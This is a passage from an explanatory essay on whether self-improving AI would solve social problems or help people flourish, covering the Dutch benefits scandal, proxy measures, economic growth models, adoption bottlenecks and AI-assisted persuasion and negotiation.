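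Software trained on earlier applications helped choose whom to investigate by giving each new application a risk score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores without seeing what had raised those scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax office €2.75 million.

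A parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020 that the government, parliament and the courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month. The committee also described how politicians pressed the tax office to be tougher after a fraud scandal in 2013, and how extra checks were supposed to pay for themselves out of recovered money. That made recovered money a proxy for honest administration, and an office could recover more by treating a missing receipt as fraud.

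The computer played a larger part here than in Robodebt in one respect, because the program itself discriminated. But investigators also acted without it, and in one case stopped the allowance for about 300 families largely because they had used the same childminding agency. If the program had been fair but the all-or-nothing rule had stayed, the tax office would have ruined a different set of families. Proportional repayment would have reduced the debt of the mother in the example to €400, though the biased program would still have treated foreigners unjustly. More accurate software might have caught more real fraud, but no degree of accuracy could justify demanding €8,000 because receipts for €500 were missing.

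### When the optimizer succeeds

Both scandals harmed people by any standard, so they don't test the more radical criticism that people could lose something important even if AI delivered everything its makers promise.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, Leo XIV (2026) holds that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it, though he denies that it is evil in itself or an enemy of humanity. He criticizes the "technocratic paradigm", a phrase Pope Francis used in 2015 for the habit of treating the world as raw material to control. A commentary in National Catholic Reporter (2026) describes this paradigm as the view that technology is the source of all human goods.

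Leo rejects this view because he thinks people flourish "not despite limitations, but often through them". Because people are finite, they need one another, and giving or receiving care is part of living well, not just a means to better health. Nurses flourish by looking after patients, and parents by bringing up children. A system that aimed to remove every need would remove these goods too, but its measures of health and comfort would show only improvement.

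Taken too far, this argument would justify keeping diseases like smallpox so that nurses had patients to care for, but Leo doesn't take it that far. He complains that rich countries spend heavily on enhancing a few people while poorer ones lack basic equipment that could save millions of lives. His argument is stronger when applied to needs that would remain even if every disease had a cure. Children would still need somebody's attention, and a parent who left that entirely to a machine would lose something even if the child did well.

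Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that the word "superhuman" already makes such losses harder to see. At a conference in 2023, she challenged the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio to explain how a system without empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) accepts that powerful AI is dangerous and needs governing, but she objects that calling it "superhuman" makes performance on tasks the measure of a person. In a passage from her book *The AI Mirror*, quoted in *Comment*, she writes that people are using AI in ways that treat humane virtues as unnecessary for efficiency. For example, a hospital that rates nurses by dressings changed per hour will count the minutes a nurse spends sitting with a frightened patient as waste.

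Vallor combines the point about measurement with more doubtful claims about AI. She writes that an AI system "is dark inside", which nobody knows how to test. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, she also expects AI that mirrors humanity's past to be unable to solve new problems, but AI has since proved theorems that nobody had proved before. The point about measurement doesn't depend on either claim. Even if a machine were conscious and brilliant, valuing people only by how they compare with it on tasks would still be a mistake.

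In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026), a writer with a background in biology, makes a similar complaint about the AI industry's favorite promise, curing cancer. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64 percent said they worried about losing jobs to AI. She thinks they fear losing more than pay, because work also gives people agency, status and a place among others. When asked to choose, Americans overwhelmingly prefer that the government create good jobs rather than pay them an income. She suggests that executives respond by promising cures for cancer because people still know how to talk about health but have lost much of the language for dignity and purpose. She concludes that even such cures would not be worth it if most people permanently lost their standing.

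The polls are only moderate evidence for this, because people may prefer jobs out of doubt that a future government would keep paying. German panel studies support Teslo better. They have found that losing a job lowers life satisfaction by much more than the lost income would explain. But Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they officially retired, although they were no more likely to have work than before. Some of the harm evidently comes from failing to do what others expect, and those expectations could change if few people had jobs.

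The Global Flourishing Study suggests the same. Averaged across its countries, flourishing was roughly level from age 18 to 49 and higher at older ages, when many people have stopped working. But most of those people chose to retire after decades of feeling useful, so the result doesn't show that a 25-year-old whom nobody has ever needed would flourish too.

Teslo's comparison also looks different to someone with cancer. A person dying of cancer loses agency and a place among others as well as health, so a cure would restore much of what Teslo values. Teslo's argument applies only if the cure also brings a loss of purpose, and she doesn't argue that it must.

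### Better measures and other institutions

Health and income are parts of flourishing as well as proxies for it. VanderWeele's questionnaire includes both, and Aristotle and Nussbaum would each count someone who lacked them as badly off. In the teacher's table, a pupil who gets only two hours of tested work gains from a push to raise the score. Very poor or sick people can gain in a similar way, because what they lack most is also what governments can most easily measure. The risk of neglecting other parts of flourishing grows as people become healthier and richer, because further gains in health and income are worth less and may require giving up more of everything else.

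Governments can also use several measures at once. Since 1990 the United Nations has published a Human Development Index that combines health, education and income. Sen helped design it, although he initially thought a single number would be too crude. Since 2010 the UN has calculated the index by multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root instead of averaging them. A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would average 0.7 but now gets about 0.62, so it can't fully make up for neglecting one area by excelling in the others.

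That works only for what the index includes. Suppose pupils need three kinds of teaching, the teacher has twelve hours, and the value of spending x, y and z hours on them is the cube root of xyz. An even split gives a value of 4. If the school rewards x and y together but can't measure z, the teacher spends six hours on each of the first two and none on the third, and the value is again 0. It may be safer to stop rewarding a measure once it is good enough. If the school in the original example pays nothing for a score above 5, the teacher has no reason to take more hours from untested work once the score reaches 5. Somebody still has to set the limit, and the teacher has to care enough to use the other five hours well.

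A measure tends to be more accurate when nothing depends on it. The Global Flourishing Study is informative partly because nobody's salary rises with the scores. If a government paid local officials for each extra point, some would encourage people to report higher scores.

People followed bad proxies long before they had computers. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail, and officials soon noticed live rats without tails. People had cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. So, as with bail scores, it is fair to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, which may be just as narrow. AI might even reduce the need for crude proxies. A language model could read a family's whole file, including a letter about a missing receipt, while older software used only a total. But the office would need a way to check the model's judgments, and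 if the office rewarded the model for recovering money, it would be relying on a crude proxy again.

Holmström and Milgrom's model may also support a more hopeful use of AI. They showed that an employer can benefit from giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. Suppose an AI tutor does ten hours' worth of the tested work and the teacher spends all ten of her hours on the untested work. The value is then 10, twice what she could achieve alone. But a school that looks only at the test score would see the same result if it dismissed the teacher and saved her salary.

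## Whether self-improving AI would change social outcomes, and how the critiques compare

Suppose AI's acceleration becomes self-sustaining, so that each new model is better than the last and arrives sooner. A city that wants to house its homeless residents could then get excellent advice within minutes, but how much sooner they would have homes depends on what else the city has to wait for.

### A ten-year reform

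Suppose a city takes ten years to rezone a district and build cheap flats there: two for analysis, three for hearings, votes and court appeals, and five for construction. If AI did the analysis instantly, the reform would take eight years, which is 1.25 times as fast, and even a system a million times more intelligent would save only those two years.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer doesn't speed up steps that have to happen one after another. If a stage takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times as fast. Analysis takes a fifth of the time here, so making it ten times as fast speeds up the reform by a factor of 1.22. Even instant analysis would raise that factor only to 1.25.

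AI could do more than this if it sped up other stages too. If robots also halved the building time, the reform would take 5.5 years and go about 1.8 times as fast. Better analysis might also pick a better reform. Suppose only one plan in four reduces homelessness, and the city learns whether a plan works only after people have moved in. If it tries plans one at a time, it needs forty years on average to reach one that works. An analyst who could pick that plan in advance, with no delay, would reduce this to eight years. But the analyst would have to predict how landlords, voters and tenants will respond, which is much harder than working quickly.

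### Rentosertib

Amodei expects AI to help most in biology, but even there trials take most of the time. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within five years. The company took about 18 months to choose a target protein and design a molecule against it, finishing by early 2021. It reported the results of a twelve-week trial in 2025. Patients on the largest single dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while patients on a placebo lost an average of 20. Both groups had fewer than twenty people.

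On September 9, 2026, Insilico dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators usually require. The lead investigator expects approval in another three to four years if things go well, which would bring the whole process to about eleven years. Instant discovery would have shortened it by a year and a half, making it about 1.16 times as fast.

Lungs scar slowly, and some side effects take months to appear, so doctors can't hurry the trial much. A good enough simulation of the body might replace some trials, but researchers would first need trials to show that it was accurate. AI could probably help more by raising the success rate, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) proposes estimating the "marginal returns to intelligence" in each field from the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is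 at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Researchers could then measure how much being smarter helps, which is the question Amodei raises.

Rentosertib is an easy case in one respect, because patients, doctors and regulators all want it to work and a breathing test can show whether it does.

### Weak links in the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Jones also devised the 1995 equation for the growth of technology. They treat production as a set of tasks done by people or machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, so no amount of software can make up for having no nurses.

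Suppose machines could do certain tasks in unlimited amounts, that these tasks now account for a share s of the economy, and that nothing else changed. Total output would then multiply by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to the tasks that software now does, about 2 percent of the American economy, and to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of it:

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
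|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

Their preferred value is 0.3. If that is right, a machine that could do an unlimited amount of everything a remote worker can do would give the economy a one-time increase of about a fifth.

This calculation leaves out the tasks that machines will take over later, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past seventy years, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, a rate that would double incomes about every seven years. Income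 then becomes infinite around 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

The historical evidence behind these simulations is uncertain. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that across private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

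They also consider what happens if machines never take over the last 5 percent of tasks. With σ at 0.3, unlimited automation of the other 95 percent would make output about 3.6 times as large. After that, output would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks. Their examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades include running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. People could choose to keep some of these tasks. If parents want a person to teach their five-year-olds, their preference limits economic growth, but Leo XIV would say that they are right to accept that.

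### When automation outruns the bottlenecks

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), reaches a much more dramatic result by combining recursive self-improvement with an economic feedback loop. In this loop, AI raises the output of the whole economy, and some of the extra money pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

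Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that this could happen once AI does 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. Automating research on computer hardware contributes the most, because that research has had much weaker diminishing returns than other research. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary goods production. In one simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, the economy reaches a singularity within six years.

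These results assume that σ equals 1, the bottom row of the table, where there are no bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and agree that bottlenecks matter. When σ is below 1, adding AI workers to the same tasks brings smaller and smaller gains. They argue that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this effect.

Jones and Tonetti's simulation of an economy that improves like the computer industry is an example of that, so the two teams disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both find that AI could transform the economy once it removes enough bottlenecks. They differ over how soon that will happen, which depends on σ and on how quickly machines take over the tasks that are hardest to automate. Nobody has good evidence about that speed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between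 economists' forecasts and those of AI executives to this issue.

Even explosive growth wouldn't necessarily reduce homelessness. Suppose a city has 101,000 households and 100,000 homes, and its voters allow no new building. If everyone's income doubles, people bid up the rents, and 1,000 households still have no home. The extra money could pay for more homes only if voters allowed construction.

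### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the main delay comes after invention. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. In slides presented to the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies build products with it, such as a program that helps people write code. Early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organizations, laws and habits adapt.

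In a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay. In some fields the gains cancel out. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to file ten times as many motions, the court will probably not decide the case any sooner.

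Some of their evidence shows how quickly a barrier can fall. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users tried one on a given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use rose sharply. Adoption had been slow partly because the menu for choosing a model was awkward, and not only because people's habits change slowly. But a product update can't remove the need for a law, so the argument is stronger for the last stage than for the earlier ones.

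Narayanan and Kapoor hold that recursive self-improvement wouldn't change their conclusion, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI and a better design can't remove them. They also wrote that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, a claim that looks less certain now that AI is speeding up AI research. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if self-improvement arrives. The concession is fair, because a clever enough plan can overcome a limit that lies outside AI. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Indian drug makers, who got around expensive Western research in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines. But this took them years of trial and error and negotiation with regulators.

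Some limits also slow AI itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discuss products, such as self-driving cars, that have to fail in the real world before they can improve. Developers have to wait for those failures, and the public may be unwilling to risk being in a car when it fails.

None of this slows down people who want to do harm. In a May 2026 post, Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that weak links may speed up the risks. If a hospital needs ten systems to function, hacking one can close it, even though perfecting one would achieve little. A society could therefore face the dangers of self-improving AI years before it gets most of the benefits.

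### What each critique denies

Arguments about bottlenecks and adoption are mostly reasons to doubt what rapid self-improvement would achieve. Other arguments are reasons to doubt that it will happen. For example, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI helps to improve AI but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. The table sorts the main critiques by which claim they are against: that AI will improve itself very fast, that such AI could solve social problems, or that people would flourish as a result.

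| Critique | What it denies | Kind of argument | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find (Thorstad) | Fast self-improvement | Economic evidence | AI progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips |
| Growth follows an S-curve (Ito) | Fast self-improvement for long | Technical | Progress passes one proposed ceiling after another |
| Self-improvement is lossy (Interconnects) | Fast self-improvement | Technical | Each generation of models speeds up the next by more |
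| Weak links (Jones and Tonetti) | Solving social problems soon | Economic model | Growth far above 2.5 percent while people still do many essential tasks |
| Slow adoption (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Solving social problems soon | History of technology | Courts and hospitals reorganize within a year or two of a new capability |
| Societies are unknowable (Ito) | Solving social problems | Theory of complex systems | Published forecasts of what new policies will do keep coming true |
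| Wicked problems (Rittel and Webber) | Solving social problems | Conceptual, about goals | Opponents agree on a test in advance and accept the result |
| Technology amplifies what is there (Toyama) | Solving social problems where institutions are weak | Field evidence | AI tutors help bad schools as much as good ones |
| Rewarded measures crowd out the rest (Holmström and Milgrom) | Flourishing | Economic theory and cases | What nobody measures holds up when officials reward what they can measure |
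| People need to be needed (Leo XIV, Teslo) | Flourishing | Ethical, partly psychological | People whom nobody depends on live well for decades |
| The story serves its tellers (O'Sullivan) | None of the three | Political | Companies that tell the story accept binding limits on their own power |

Some of these tests are incomplete. If people whom nobody depends on said for decades that they were content, Teslo's psychological claim would be in doubt, but Leo could still hold that they were missing something. If opposing sides agreed on a test for a problem, Rittel and Webber could answer that the problem had never been wicked. Unless they name the wicked problems in advance, their claim is true by definition.

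The technical objections and the social critiques mostly address different questions, so resolving one would not resolve the other. If researchers found that AI progress sustains itself, Thorstad would have been wrong about growth, but a city's residents would still disagree about how many innocent people the police may search to prevent a robbery. If AI progress stalled instead, that would not support Rittel and Webber's critique, because residents might still reach agreement using existing AI.

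People often judge claims about AI's social effects by how fast AI is improving. Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor called the reaction strange, since they expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly. An optimist who answers Ito by pointing to a newly proved theorem also mistakes progress in AI for progress on social problems.

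The question of whether AI can improve itself overlaps in a few places with the question of whether it can solve social problems. Ito raised the S-curve objection in a manifesto about society, but it is a technical objection that can be tested by measuring AI progress. Bottlenecks can limit both AI research, which needs experiments and chips, and social reform, which needs hearings and construction. Self-improvement and social problem-solving both work best where someone can check the answer.

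Checking results is harder for a city than for an AI developer, though. When nobody can judge a research idea today, somebody will usually find out whether it works within a few years by building a model with it. AI that learned to predict those results would improve itself faster. It would also give the city better advice, since many policy disputes are partly about what will work. But the residents could watch a shelter operate for ten years, agree on everything that happened there, and still disagree about whether it was a success.

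### Persuading, negotiating and redesigning institutions

A defender of the Singularity can answer most of the social critics by saying that their idea of intelligence is too narrow. In the ten-year reform, neighbors who object, officials who protect their budgets and judges who hear appeals cause three years of delay. Some human politicians are far better than others at getting such people to agree, so skill evidently matters. A system much more skilled than any politician might win over the neighbors, settle the appeals and design a planning office that works. If problems are wicked because people disagree, such a system could make them tame.

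Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Current systems can already persuade people of some things. In 2024, American researchers reported that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published in 2025, found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate. Neither result contradicts the prediction, because giving up a conspiracy theory isn't against anyone's interests and people lose nothing by changing an answer in a survey.

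But suppose the prediction is wrong. In a neighborhood of 100 voters, 40 favor a homeless shelter, and the system can change 30 minds in either direction, as its operator chooses. The shelter would get 70 votes if the city operated the system and 10 if the opponents did. We could tell from the result who controlled the system but almost nothing about what the neighbors want, because the operator would have settled the disagreement by making the choice for them.

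Persuasion can also inform people. Some neighbors may oppose the shelter because they expect burglaries, and change their minds when they see the records of similar shelters. They would probably still agree if they knew exactly how the system had persuaded them. A system that finds out who is lonely and befriends them would fail that test. It also matters whether the system could have persuaded them of the opposite view just as easily. It could have with a trick, but usually not with honest evidence, because the evidence tends to favor one side.

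AI can also help people find what they agree on. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described a system that collects a written opinion from each member of a group and drafts several statements that might suit everyone. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts, uses a voting rule to choose one, and revises it after members criticize it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The advantage was modest, and the researchers had to choose the voting rule, but members could read the result and reject it.

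Negotiation works best when people want different things and can trade. Suppose the shelter is worth $5 million to the city, and the neighbors would accept it for anything over $2 million. A new park costing $3 million would leave both sides better off. But the neighbors have a reason to ask for $6 million, and the city to claim it can afford only $1 million. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side knows only its own figure and neither can be sure a deal is worthwhile, no bargaining rule can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens. The proof assumes that both sides are free to refuse a deal and that no outsider adds money.

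A more intelligent mediator can't get around the proof by reasoning better, though it could by finding out the true figures, for example from the neighbors' messages and bank accounts. That would make more deals possible, but if the city's negotiator saw the figures too, the neighbors would get barely more than $2 million. Whether the neighbors gained or lost from having a more intelligent mediator would depend on whom it worked for.

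Some people go further and expect AI to make existing institutions unnecessary. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) mock writers who treat it as "an alkahest that will dissolve the dross and cruft of human institutions". (An alkahest is the alchemists' universal solvent.) In the ten-year reform, once AI has done the analysis and robots have halved the building time, the work would still take 5.5 years. Abolishing the hearings, votes and appeals would cut that to 2.5 years, a quarter of the original time. The city could instead keep them and use AI to summarize documents, answer residents' questions overnight and find a free courtroom, which might save a year. Removing these clerical delays takes nothing from anyone, but the rest of the time spent on hearings, votes and appeals allows people to object, including those who would lose their houses to the project.

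The existing process doesn't treat everyone's choices equally, though. Political scientists who studied planning meetings in Massachusetts found that the people who spoke were more likely than other voters to own their homes, and most opposed new housing. When a city defers to the neighbors, it also takes a choice away from people who need a shelter, who rarely get to speak at such meetings. AI could interview every resident, including those living outdoors, and give the council their answers. Residents would still need time to read one another's answers and change their minds before they voted, and a faster computer wouldn't shorten that by much.
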